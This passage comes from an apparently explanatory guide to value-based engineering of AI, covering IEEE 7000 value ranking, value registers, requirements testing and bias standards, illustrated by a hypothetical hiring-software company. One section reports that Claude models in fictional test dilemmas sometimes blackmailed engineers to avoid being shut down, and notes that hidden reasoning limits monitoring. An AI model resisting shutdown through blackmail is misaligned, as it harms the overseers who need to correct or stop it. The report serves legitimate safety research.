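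This route is weak because an official can complete the form without speaking to anyone. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticised the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and called for active participation. The Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, suggest involving stakeholders. *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory version of the assessment that deployers can choose to use. An assessor who doesn't consult stakeholders might correctly identify a privacy risk in the shop but never learn that older customers were struggling to find a member of staff.

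Another problem is that a deployer assesses a system shortly before using it, when someone else has already built it and major changes are expensive. The screening company should therefore start while it can still change the design, instead of waiting for the council's form. It can ask applicants and recruiters the ethical questions, then go through the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights one right at a time and add anything they left out.

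## Ranking values and handling conflicts between them

Stakeholders of the telemedicine start-up named 253 possible benefits and 214 possible harms when they answered the three ethical questions. A team can't design for all 467 at once, so it has to group them into core values, rank those values, and find a way to choose between them when they conflict.

### From hundreds of effects to an ordered few

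The Value Lead does the grouping. In the telemedicine project, this took several days and produced 14 core values. For example, stakeholders had mentioned control over health data, data security and anonymity separately, and all three became qualities of privacy. Spiekermann and Winkler picked the core values by counting how often each value came up, but they warn that a count can miss an essential value that few people mention. If only one person in the screening company's workshop raises the treatment of disabled applicants, a count will put it near the bottom. The Value Lead should therefore use their own judgement as well, then ask the stakeholders whether the list is right.

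Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values using seven criteria from IEEE 7000. Spiekermann and Winkler trace the criteria to Kant's duty ethics and to the expectations of the organisation and the outside world, but they don't say which criterion comes from which source. The table paraphrases each criterion, with a suggested source and an invented question for the screening company.

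| Criterion | Likely source | Question for the screening company |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids needless harm | Stakeholders' view of the consequences | Would rejected applicants accept that employers should use it? |
| The organisation does not use people merely as a means | Duty ethics | Does it collect CVs mainly to sell the data? |
| Leaders can take responsibility for the ranking under their own principles | Duty ethics | Would the chief executive defend it to an applicant? |
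| The organisation respects ethical principles it has already stated | Its own commitments | Does the ranking fit the pledge on its website? |
| The organisation can commit to the ranking in its business mission | Its own commitments | Will it keep to the ranking if a big customer objects? |
| The environment is preserved as far as possible | Outside expectations | Does a larger model improve the results enough to justify the electricity? |
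| The organisation considers existing ethical guidelines | Outside expectations | Has anyone compared the ranking with a published list? |

None of the seven mentions the law. Spiekermann and Winkler count laws and human rights agreements among the outside expectations, and in their earlier account, these limit what a company may prioritise. Even if the screening company ranked privacy last, it would still have to obey data protection law.

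### Ranking instead of trading off

Spiekermann and Winkler say that teams using IEEE 7000 rank core values rather than treat them as trade-offs. The idea comes from Scheler, who thought that values have a natural order in which higher values last longer, go deeper and are worth having for their own sake. Respect is higher than efficiency, for example, because it always makes sense to ask what efficiency is good for. On this view, a telemedicine company that sacrifices respect between doctors to get a faster referral database has made a mistake, even if it thinks it has struck a balance.

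A ranking can change what a company builds. The researchers advised the telemedicine company to put knowledge first and become a network where doctors help each other with difficult diagnoses, which would have required storing and sharing patient data with strong privacy protection. The chief executive put equality first instead, which pointed to a help desk that quickly refers any patient to a specialist and keeps very little data.

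Ranking is less helpful when a design choice serves one value and harms another. Suppose the screening company ranks fairness first and privacy second, and considers making applicants explain any career gap. This would be fairer to someone who had been caring for a parent, because recruiters could see the reason for the gap. But other applicants would have to disclose a miscarriage or a period of depression.

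If the company applies its ranking strictly, it should demand any private detail that makes the shortlist even slightly fairer, which hardly anyone would accept. If it applies the ranking loosely, it still has to make a trade-off by deciding how much privacy to give up for how much fairness. Scheler's order doesn't settle this, because people want both fairness and privacy for their own sake. In their earlier account, Spiekermann and Winkler concede that values sometimes contradict each other and that engineers then have to make trade-offs in ranking them.

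The fashion shop's location tracking raises the same difficulty. If stakeholders rank help above privacy, Spiekermann and Winkler expect the legal check to move privacy to the top, or at least high enough for the system to comply. That protects customers from the worst outcome, but the team would still have to decide how closely to track them within the law. A ranking is therefore most useful for deciding what a product is for, and a team needs another way to resolve conflicts within the design.

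### Thresholds, weights and redesign

*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes several ways to handle such conflicts. One is to set a minimum for each value and accept only designs that meet every minimum. The screening company could decide that no applicant should have to reveal health information, which would rule out the compulsory explanation however much it improved fairness. Minimums are easy to explain and check, and they protect people from having their interests outweighed. However, several designs may pass, or none may, and a team may stop improving its design once it meets the minimums.

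Another way is to score each design on each value and add up the scores using explicit weights. The figures below are invented.

| Design | Fairness (out of 10) | Privacy (out of 10) | Total, fairness weighted 60% | Total, fairness weighted 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory explanation | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Optional explanation | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

With fairness weighted at 60%, the compulsory design scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2. The optional design scores higher at that weight but lower at 70%, and the two tie at 62.5%. Few people could say whether fairness deserves 60% or 70% of the weight, so a team that uses weights should always report where the result would change. Using weights at least makes people state their assumptions. But there is no natural unit for comparing fairness with privacy, and a design with a high total can still cause severe harm.

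The best solution, when possible, is to redesign the system so that the conflict disappears. A team can sometimes do this by specifying a value differently. The screening company had taken fairness to mean giving credit for good reasons for a gap. If it instead takes fairness to mean ignoring gaps altogether, nobody needs to explain one. This might make the software slightly less accurate if gaps help predict how well people will work, so the company should check whether they do.

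In other cases the team has to invent a design that resolves the conflict. Early full-body airport scanners showed staff intimate details of passengers' bodies, so privacy and security seemed to conflict. In *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering* (2023), Spiekermann describes how manufacturers replaced the image with a stick figure. Passengers still had to raise their hands like suspects, and a competitor later sold a scanner that let them keep their hands down. *Values in Design and Responsible Innovation* (Taebi, 2021) uses the same scanners as a case and adds safety to the values at stake. However, a redesign does not guarantee that a system delivers the values it was meant to reconcile. Spiekermann cites a 2015 news report that the scanners had missed fake weapons and explosives 96% of the time in covert American tests.

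A sensible order is to look for a redesign first, then set thresholds for harms that nobody should have to bear, and use weights only to choose among the designs that remain.

Van de Poel separates these conflicts from disagreements between people, who may dispute whether a value is relevant, how much it matters, what it means or what it requires of the design. People sometimes agree on a feature for different reasons. An applicant might want the optional box because it protects privacy, and a recruiter because it shortens the form. Negotiation is riskier, because the result may suit whoever has the most power. One safeguard from value sensitive design is to avoid any feature that even a small group strongly opposes. If disabled applicants object strongly to the compulsory explanation, the company should drop it, even if most applicants don't mind.

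### Developers and the public

A ranking of values depends on who makes it. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) compared AI practitioners with a sample of Americans matched to the census. They recruited most of the practitioners through Twitter. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 140 practitioners and 516 members of the public.

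Each respondent chose the five values they considered most important from a list of 12. Among the public, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. The survey defined performance as consistently giving good, accurate and prompt results. Developers at the screening company might therefore pay too little attention to whether the software judges applicants correctly, which applicants care about a great deal.

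The groups agreed more when they had to choose between two values. Both put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and privacy ahead of performance. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned towards fairness, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for demographics and experience. Across both groups and a further 607 online crowdworkers, people favoured performance in a system that predicts disease, but fairness in one that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. A company should therefore not copy a ranking from one product to another.

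Among practitioners, 52% identified as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public. This political difference accounted for about 27% of the gap in how the two groups evaluated fairness. People who had experienced discrimination did not rate fairness as more important than other people did.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It came out before ChatGPT, covered only the United States and relied on practitioners who volunteered. Roberts and Zarrin point out that it could reveal little about why people ranked values as they did. Jakesch and colleagues also warn that what most people prefer does not determine what should come first. A representative sample of the public also differs from the people a system affects, and most of the 516 respondents had probably never been turned down by hiring software.

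### Asking a language model instead

Language models are tempting substitutes for people because they answer at once and cost very little. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) gave Jakesch and colleagues' questions to language models and compared the answers with the published results. They started with 23 models, ran each prompt 50 times, and focused on the eight that answered most consistently.

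All eight chose fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability, which were also the practitioners' top five. The public's list had performance instead of fairness. Yamani and colleagues suggest that developers' values may get into models through training data and human feedback, but did not test this.

They conclude that the models are generally closer to practitioners than to the public, but the evidence comes mostly from the choice of five values. When the models rated values in particular settings, their ratings had an average correlation of about 0.70 with the public's and 0.68 with practitioners'. When the models chose between pairs of values, their choices were very close to those of both groups, which had largely agreed with each other.

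The models' answers also predicted their decisions poorly. In a final task, the models ranked software requirements that each served one of six values. They had tended to rate fairness and privacy above performance when asked directly, but here they ranked performance first or second in three of the four settings. Yamani and colleagues compared each value's position in this task with its position in the earlier ratings, and found an exact match in 17.7% of cases and a match within two places in 78%. Two random orderings of six values would match exactly about 17% of the time and within two places about 67% of the time, so the agreement was not much better than chance. Part of the mismatch may come from the requirements, since a model could rate privacy as important but a particular privacy feature as unnecessary.

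Most of these models date from 2024, and current ones may answer differently. But even a better model would have nothing to lose from the ranking, unlike an applicant. If the screening company's developers put fairness first and a language model agrees, the team may count this as two separate opinions, when the model has partly learned its answer from people like them. A model can help by suggesting values the team has missed or drafting workshop questions. The ranking should come from applicants and recruiters, and the team should record where its own ranking differed from theirs. Jakesch and colleagues similarly suggest that practitioners justify any choice that goes against commonly held preferences.

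### Executives have the last word

Critics can object that this process consults many people and then lets executives approve the result. The telemedicine company's chief executive was free to reject the researchers' advice. Equality is admirable, but the version the chief executive chose also needed less infrastructure and reduced some privacy costs. An executive with worse motives could choose whichever value suits the existing business plan. The business mission criterion makes this easier, because an executive can always say that the company could not commit to a less profitable ranking.

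IEEE 7000 allows for commercial aims. Its statement of purpose, reproduced by the AI Standards Hub, a British database of standards, includes balancing time and budget constraints with long-term social responsibility. According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC/IEEE edition, the standard works best when top management takes responsibility for the product. Executives who dislike a ranking of values will probably abandon it the first time the project misses a deadline.

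Supporters reply that executives have to personally endorse the ranking they choose. Spiekermann wants them to do so publicly and to publish an Ethical Policy Statement summarising the core values, which the value register then links to the system's requirements. The experts whom Spiekermann and Winkler consulted also recommended that executives not impose a ranking by "brute force" or without stakeholders' true consent, but this was only a recommendation. The method also allows for abandoning a product on ethical grounds, though executives make that decision too.

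The record constrains the executives only if it includes what they rejected. The researchers published both versions, so outsiders know that the telemedicine company's chief executive overruled the advice. An ordinary policy statement would have announced only a commitment to equality. The screening company should therefore keep the stakeholders' ranking beside the final one, with a reason for each change, and let an auditor see both rankings.

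### Signs of a poor ranking

The most obvious sign is that every value is rated "high", which happens easily. Respondents in the 2022 survey generally rated values as very or extremely important, and five of the eight language models consistently did so for every value. People have to rank values, or choose between pairs of them, before their answers can guide a design.

A ranking may also have no effect on the product. A reviewer can test this by swapping the first value with the fourth and asking the team what it would build differently. The telemedicine company could have given a detailed answer. If the screening company's team can't name a feature that would change, its ranking probably isn't affecting the product.

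The final ranking is also suspect if it matches the business plan written before anyone spoke to stakeholders, or if the company has never given anything up for its top value. Either could be a coincidence. But a company that ranks fairness first and keeps the career-gap filter because customers like it has in practice ranked its customers' wishes above fairness, and it should record that.

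## Turning values into requirements that can be built and tested

A developer who learns that privacy comes second in the company's ranking still doesn't know what to build. Teams using IEEE 7000 therefore write ethical value requirements, which are organisational or technical requirements that serve a value the team has identified. Spiekermann and Winkler call them the "bridge" between the values at stake and the system's detailed specification.

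### From privacy to a test result

Suppose the screening company adds video interviews and wants its software to analyse the recordings. Privacy is a core value, and informed consent is one of the value qualities of privacy. For the telemedicine start-up, Spiekermann and Winkler turned the same quality into four requirements. Patients should get a meaningful description of how the company uses their data, agree to that use voluntarily, be able to decline easily, and understand what they agree to.

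Two testers could easily disagree about whether a description is "meaningful", so Spiekermann and Winkler recommend setting a minimum threshold for each requirement. Informed consent shows why thresholds are needed, because European data protection law requires it, but many firms offer long legal texts that few people can follow, or cover half the screen until the user agrees.

The screening company could write, "After reading the description once, at least 90% of lay users can say what data is collected." The 90% is only an example, and a real team would have to agree on a figure with its stakeholders.

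The team then looks for threats, meaning anything that could stop the company from meeting the requirement, and designs a control for each one. Nervous applicants may skip the description to get the interview over with, so the company could send it a day earlier and keep it to one short screen. A later version of the software might also start to analyse tone of voice without anyone updating the description. To prevent that, the company could block any release that collects a type of data the description doesn't mention.

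The value register links these steps through a numbering system. An entry might look like this:

| Number | Step | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Core value | Privacy |
| 2.1 | Value quality | Informed consent |
| 2.1.1 | Ethical value requirement | After one reading, at least 90% of lay users can say what data the video interview collects |
| 2.1.1.1 | Threat | Applicants click past the description |
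| 2.1.1.1.1 | Control | One short screen, sent the day before; the interview product manager is responsible |
| 2.1.1.T | Test | 100 people from outside the company read the description once and list the data |
| 2.1.1.R | Result | 93 passed; the company has not yet shown that it meets the threshold |

The result may look like a pass, since 93% is more than 90%. But another 100 people might have done worse. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard way to calculate it is the Wilson formula:

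(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share who passed (0.93), n is the number of people (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 86% to 97%, so the true rate could well be below 90%. At least 96 of the 100 people would have to pass for the whole interval to be above the threshold. If the pass rate stayed at 93%, testing 500 people would be enough, because the interval would then run from just over 90% to about 95%.

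The company should decide before the test whether the whole interval has to be above 90%, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the easier rule. It should also recruit people who resemble its applicants, including some who read slowly or have a different first language.

A pass would show only that people understood the description. Applicants may still feel that they won't get the job if they decline, so the requirement that consent be voluntary needs its own test. The company could compare the shortlisting rates of applicants who decline the video analysis and similar applicants who accept it.

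### What else goes into the register

The register also records who took part, which stakeholders disagreed and who approved each decision. Spiekermann and Winkler want engineers to sign for the level of risk they accept when they choose a control, just as executives endorse the ranking of values. They contrast this with Volkswagen, where it took months to work out who had decided to build the misleading emissions software. They also think the team should reconsider any decision that nobody is willing to sign for.

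Signatures probably make people more careful, although Spiekermann and Winkler did not test this. Signing could also leave a junior engineer responsible for a choice that a manager forced on the team. The register should therefore show who set the budget and the deadline as well as who chose the control.

The team keeps using the register after launch. If a control fails or an unexpected effect appears, the team records it in the register and works through the requirements and threats again. For example, applicants might understand the description and start hiding their wheelchairs from the camera. That would suggest a problem with dignity or fairness that the original entry did not cover.

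### Three design paths

Some requirements call for new software and others for a change in how people work. Spiekermann and Winkler describe three paths.

| Path | When it applies | What happens | Example at the screening company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational measure | People or policies can meet the requirement | Managers assign staff, change a policy or make an agreement | Recruiters phone applicants who decline the video interview |
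| Standard risk-based design | The system has to change, and the stakes are not unusually high | The team lists threats to the requirement and designs a control for each | A short description, sent the day before |
| High-risk design | Critical values such as health or security are at stake, the system is especially risky, or a regulator demands an impact assessment | The team also judges the possible harm and its likelihood, chooses controls to match, and records the remaining risk | Protecting recordings that reveal a disability |

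Developers can easily overlook the organisational path. In the telemedicine project, none of the five example requirements for equality was technical. The company had promised to refer uninsured patients to good specialists, and a database could not make that possible unless enough specialists agreed to treat poor patients at an affordable price. Similarly, the fashion shop's help button was useless without staff to answer it.

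The standard path suits most technical requirements and fits how many companies already develop software. The team builds the controls into a prototype along with the product's ordinary functions, then tests it with real users. Spiekermann and Winkler also recommend creating personas for indirect stakeholders. Personas are imaginary but realistic people who stand in for users during design. The screening company might invent a referee who never agreed to appear in an applicant's video.

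On the high-risk path, the team first asks what would happen to each stakeholder if the company failed to meet the requirement. If recordings leaked, a future employer might learn about an applicant's stammer or illness, so the recordings need strong protection. The team then considers how a leak could happen. Security engineers can sometimes estimate the probability of an attack, but many social threats are hard to quantify. For these, Spiekermann and Winkler accept a judgement about whether the threat is realistic.

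Controls usually come in several strengths. The company could delete recordings after six months, delete them after a week, or analyse interviews live and store nothing. The last option is the strongest, and given the possible harm, the company should have a good reason for choosing a weaker one. Even if nothing is stored, a recruiter could film the screen with a phone, and the register should list that as a remaining risk.

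This path can be expensive because existing components may not fit a risk-based design, so a company may have to build the system from scratch. A team on the high-risk path may also need another standard, because that path relies on impact assessment methods standardised by other bodies, whereas the middle path follows IEEE 7000's own process.

### Van de Poel's hierarchy

Van de Poel's values hierarchy puts values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is something the design should achieve or avoid for the sake of the value, and a design requirement makes the norm specific enough to build. For the screening company, the value could be privacy, the norm could be that applicants know what the company collects, and the requirement could be a one-screen description that 90% of lay users understand.

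A team can read the hierarchy downwards to work out what a value requires in this product, or upwards to check what each requirement is for. Reading upwards helps to expose features that serve no value. Reading downwards takes judgement, because privacy does not logically entail a one-screen description. Critics can therefore accept the value and still dispute the norm or the requirement.

Norms in van de Poel's hierarchy play roughly the same role as value qualities and the more general ethical value requirements in IEEE 7000. Spiekermann and Winkler are wary of starting from norms, since a government could make total transparency a norm to watch its citizens. But they use "norms" to mean a group's rules of acceptable conduct. Their objection has little force against the hierarchy, because its norms come from a value and have to be justified by it.

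The hierarchy fits on one page, so it works well for explaining a design to applicants or managers. It does not cover how to find threats, assign controls or run tests. A team can draw the hierarchy first, then use IEEE 7000's chain for the requirements that matter most.

### User stories and cards

Many software companies use agile methods, in which a team works in short rounds called sprints and picks its tasks from a shared list called the backlog. A value that isn't on that list is unlikely to affect the product.

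Agile teams often write requirements as user stories, which have the form "As a [user], I want [something], so that [benefit]." *Making ethics practical* (Halme, Jantunen and colleagues, 2024) describes ethical user stories, which add a reference to the ethical framework behind them. In one example, from a project on AI for managing passengers at harbours, a passenger wants the system not to store data unnecessarily, so that nobody can misuse or steal it. The story is done when data handling follows the GDPR, the operator has communicated its privacy policy, and the system anonymises or destroys identifying data within the legal time limit.

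A tester can check the last condition once somebody fills in the time limit. "Follows the GDPR" is much harder to check because it covers dozens of duties. Some teams write conditions in a stricter form. *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories in SMART terminal* (2021) describes this form, which states that given a situation, when someone does something, then a certain result follows. It works well for the screening company's release check. Testing the 90% threshold also requires a sample of people, since one user who understands the description proves very little.

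The card in the harbour story comes from ECCOLA, a deck of 21 cards on eight themes, such as data, fairness and accountability. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2020, *ECCOLA*) based the deck mainly on *Ethically Aligned Design* and the EU expert group's guidelines. Each card explains why an issue matters, lists questions and gives a practical example. One question on the communication card is whether users know they are dealing with an AI system. The team picks the relevant cards for each sprint and writes down what it decides. The cards do not provide answers, so a team can discuss one thoughtfully and still build the wrong thing.

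Halme and colleagues studied 689 user stories in three phases. In the first, 15 student teams spent six weeks on a project for a real company, and nine of the teams used four ECCOLA cards. About 61% of the stories from the teams with cards focused on people more than technology, compared with 31% from the other teams. The stories from the teams with cards also scored higher on a standard quality checklist. But the cards did not lead teams to write more about the cards' topics. Security came up in 15% of stories in both groups, although one card was about security. The teams with cards had more experience of agile work, which may account for some of the difference in quality.

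In the second phase, students individually wrote stories for an imaginary system. Stories with a reported time took 18 minutes on average, and ethical stories took no longer than others. This can help answer a manager who says there is no time, although it excludes the time needed to learn the cards and build the features.

The third phase involved the harbour project's industrial partners. Three workshops with 51 participants produced 367 notes, which eight researchers turned into 254 stories. This shows that practitioners can supply the material, but a company without researchers to do this would have to write the stories itself. Halme and colleagues left open how companies prioritise such stories and put them into products.

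Evidence on the cards alone is also thin. *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021) reports that the cards made developers and product managers pay more attention to ethics even when nobody enforced their use. That compares well with RESOLVEDD, which none of the student teams wanted to keep using. However, *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) notes that nobody had analysed ECCOLA beyond its own development and validation, and its creators also worked on the user story trials. According to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), teams can trace ethical user stories forwards and backwards, but the stories are difficult to use on larger projects.

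### Is IEEE 7000 too heavy?

The most common complaint about IEEE 7000 is that it takes too much effort. *Value-Driven Analysis and Design* (2024) reports that people find some standards of this kind hard to understand and cumbersome to use, which gives busy developers a reason to ignore good advice. At the screening company, the numbered chain for one value quality already has seven entries, and a product with 14 core values could need hundreds of entries.

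Spiekermann and Winkler concede that the work takes extra time and may not fit tight budgets. They answer in part that only the most serious requirements need the high-risk path. They also think the records save time when something goes wrong.

Other researchers have tried to fit the standard's ideas into methods that developers already know. *Value-Driven Analysis and Design* proposes seven steps, from understanding the business to designing the software, and builds on a popular way of modelling software around the business it serves. It lets a team decide separately on each part of a system, so the screening company could keep its scheduling tool and abandon video analysis. The method may not be less work than IEEE 7000, since its steps include finding all stakeholders and ranking their values. It helps mainly because developers recognise the diagrams and vocabulary. The proposal was new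 in 2024 and had no known uses.

*Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering* (Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer, 2024) keeps IEEE 7000's value register and ethical value requirements but connects them to agile routines. Teams add the affected value to the "so that" part of a user story and hold an ethics review. The researchers also built a simple tool that searches code and project documents for signs that a value may be at risk. The tool worked technically but raised ethical concerns itself, and they concluded it needed more research. They had tried their methods only in their own projects, and case studies and surveys were still to come.

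No trial has compared these lighter methods with the full standard. Until one does, a small team could reasonably use stories and cards for most values, and reserve the complete chain of threats, controls and tests for the two or three values whose violation could do the most harm.

### When the component is a language model

Ordinary software usually does the same thing each time, so a tester can check once per release that recording stays blocked until the applicant has seen the description. With a language model, or an agent that uses one to carry out tasks, the control is often a plain-English instruction or a behavior learned in training, which may work in 99 conversations and fail in the next. The requirement should therefore state an acceptable failure rate and the settings in which that rate applies.

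Suppose an assistant based on a language model answers applicants' questions and must not reveal anyone else's data. The team runs 300 varied conversations without a leak. A system that leaked in 1% of conversations would have about a 5% chance of passing this test (0.99^300), so the test cannot rule out rates much below 1%. If 20,000 applicants each had one conversation with the assistant, a 1% rate would mean about 200 leaks. A stronger control is to give the assistant access only to the logged-in applicant's file, so that it has no one else's data to reveal.

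Developers have also begun to write values into the instructions they give coding agents, AI systems that write and change software. More than 60,000 open-source projects keep these instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads before it starts. Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, searched for files that seemed to contain ethical guidance, inspected 25 projects and published examples from six.

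Some instructions are much more specific than others. The instruction in one file is to follow "all guidelines for ethical AI", which gives the agent little to act on. Another file lists names such as John Smith and Lakshmi Patel, with an instruction to check whether people with the same qualifications get different results. This is close to a test the screening company could run. Other files call for accessible products, writing that non-native English speakers can follow, or no moral lectures.

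Treude and colleagues chose their examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common the practice is. A larger study they cite, covering 2,303 instruction files, found mostly technical information and few instructions about security. Treude and colleagues also did not test whether agents obey the ethical instructions, and they call for experiments that compare agents' behaviour with and without the files. For now, an instruction in such a file is best treated as a proposed control that still needs testing. Where possible, a company should back it up with a restriction the agent cannot bypass, such as denying the agent access to real applicants' data.

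### Testing a value in more than one setting

Training a value into a model does not guarantee that the model will act on it in every setting. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training used ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas the model acted as an agent with tools such as email.

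The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also showed good ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with more data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so anyone relying on the original test alone would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

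The improvement carried over better to other situations when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and gets thoughtful advice. These conversations were quite unlike the test, but they produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it right actions. Their experiments used older Claude models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

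In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and behaviour, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that a newer Claude model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. A company that plans to catch bad decisions by reading a model's explanations should therefore have another control.

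A buyer cannot easily predict a model's values from how its maker trained it, either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical final training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had learned from earlier.

The screening company should therefore test the privacy requirement wherever it uses the model. The assistant might refuse to discuss other applicants in a chat but paste one person's medical history into a summary for a recruiter. The tests should use the finished product, including the name the company gives the assistant. Many companies rename the models they buy, and in one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a different name.

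Public tests can help a team get started. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) names three that measure privacy violations by language models. But a good score on them does not show how the assistant will behave with the company's own recruiters, documents and tools. The team should also hide some test settings from its developers while they adjust the instructions. If the assistant does well on the familiar tests and badly on the hidden ones, the developers have probably fixed the test cases without fixing the underlying problem.

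### Where the chain usually breaks

Some requirements, such as "The system shall respect applicants' privacy", merely restate the value and can't be tested. A reviewer can ask the team to describe a test result that would count as a failure. If the team can't, it should go back to the value quality and write a more specific requirement.

Controls also fail when nobody is responsible for them. The screening company's release check works only while someone keeps the list of data types up to date. Spiekermann and Winkler cite research in which 40% of engineers did not feel responsible for the privacy and security of their systems, and many left such matters to the legal department. Organisational controls are at even greater risk, because responsibility for them is split between engineers and managers, who may rarely work together. Each control needs one named owner, and the register should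 record who takes over when that person leaves.

Supplier components are the hardest problem to fix. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, less than 30% of today's software is custom-built, and the rest often consists of modules that buyers cannot examine. The telemedicine start-up had a budget for five people and needed another company's video software, so it might have had no control over that company's security or use of data. A large supplier can refuse a buyer's request for access to its system.

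The screening company can still test a closed component from outside, send it less data, and ask for a contract that requires notice of changes. None of these measures will show how long the video partner keeps recordings, so if the partner won't say, the company should find another partner or record the interviews itself. If it uses the partner anyway, it should record in the register that nobody has inspected the component, along with the name of the executive who accepted the risk.

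## Setting and testing requirements for equitable outcomes

A fairness requirement involves more choices than the privacy requirement did. The screening company has to name the groups it will compare and choose a fairness metric, a measure of how differently the software treats those groups. It also has to set a tolerance, the largest difference it will accept. IEEE 7003, ISO/IEC TS 12791 and the draft European standard prEN 18283 guide this work, but all three leave the choice of metric and tolerance to the company.

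### What goes into a bias profile

The bias profile is the core of IEEE 7003. The team fills it in while identifying the people the system affects, examining the data, assessing the risks of bias and evaluating the results. The profile also states boundaries of acceptability, meaning how much difference between groups the team will accept.

The IEEE 7003 working group distinguishes "productive bias", which guides a system's recommendations, from harmful bias that adds to inequality. In IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias*, working group member Clare James gives the example of a women's health app, which should be biased towards women. Likewise, the screening software should favour people who can do the job. If the profile states that aim, a reviewer can ask whether the career-gap filter serves it.

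The standard also covers how users interpret results, including the risk that they confuse correlation with causation. For example, a recruiter might see that applicants with career gaps get low scores and conclude that gaps make people worse at their jobs. According to IEEE, the standard is meant to help a system's creators define, measure and communicate bias. It doesn't prescribe ways to reduce bias, so a team that finds an unacceptable difference will need guidance from another source, such as TS 12791.

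Draft prEN 18283 requires a bias profile too, as part of the system's technical documentation. Napolitano objects that only the company and the authorities will see it. Applicants will have no right to know in advance which fairness objective the company chose or what difference it considers acceptable, so they may never find out that they missed an interview because of a badly chosen threshold. The screening company can partly fix this by publishing its metric and tolerance.

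### Choosing groups and tolerances before the test

TS 12791 has the most detailed rules for testing, but *Standardised bias?* notes that it is a technical specification, not a full standard. According to the published ISO/IEC text, CEN approved it in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years, and planned to ask members after two years whether to turn it into a European standard.

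The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), which has the same clauses as the published edition, requires a company to set tolerances for how often its system gives correct results. The company must set them before evaluating the system and must justify its choice. Limits on outputs must be numbers, such as a maximum false positive rate. The company must also declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system works. If the system is less accurate for one group, the company must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why.

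Napolitano reports that draft prEN 18283 follows the same order, with companies choosing and justifying a metric for each risk and setting their tolerances before testing.

Companies using the European draft start from Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to decide which groups are at risk. The article lists social origin and property as well as sex, race, disability and age, so it would prompt the screening company to consider social class. Carers are not on the list, but it is open-ended, so the company can add them.

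The draft's scope may let companies leave out groups that are inconvenient to account for. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the German listing for the draft, says the scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A company whose specification never mentions carers could argue that carers' low scores are not unwanted bias. The scope also refers to the AI Act, which limits this argument but doesn't settle it. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that neither the Act nor EU data protection law specifies how to measure bias. That choice falls to companies, standards bodies and, ultimately, whoever interprets discrimination law.

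A company should not leave the choice to its data scientists alone. France's supervisor for banks and insurers, ACPR (2026), argues that fairness involves strategic trade-offs for which the whole institution is responsible. Managers will find a tolerance easier to judge if the team expresses it as the number of people affected. If 10,000 qualified women a year apply through the screening software, a five-point tolerance allows it to shortlist up to 500 fewer of them than if it shortlisted them at the same rate as qualified men.

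### Testing the data, the model and the product

TS 12791 requires both static testing, in which the team examines the data without running the system, and dynamic testing, in which the team runs the model and then the whole system. For each at-risk group, the team checks whether the data are representative and whether the group's records are missing or corrupted more often than those of other groups. The screening company might find that its software often misreads CVs laid out for a screen reader. The team also has to document why it uses each input and consider whether any input is a proxy for a demographic category, as a career gap can be for sex.

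For dynamic testing, the team needs data it did not use for training. This data has to include extreme inputs from each at-risk group, such as a CV with 15 years of unpaid care, because a model that works on typical women's CVs may fail on unusual ones. Where appropriate, the team must also check whether the interface makes bias worse, for instance by leading recruiters to rely too heavily on the score.

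Testing the whole product can reveal problems that tests of its parts miss. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes a hiring system with a CV reader that ignores demographic information, a ranking algorithm that equalises selection rates, and an employer's cut-off that passes a common legal test. Each part looks compliant, but together they can still discriminate. The employer is legally responsible but can't inspect its suppliers' methods.

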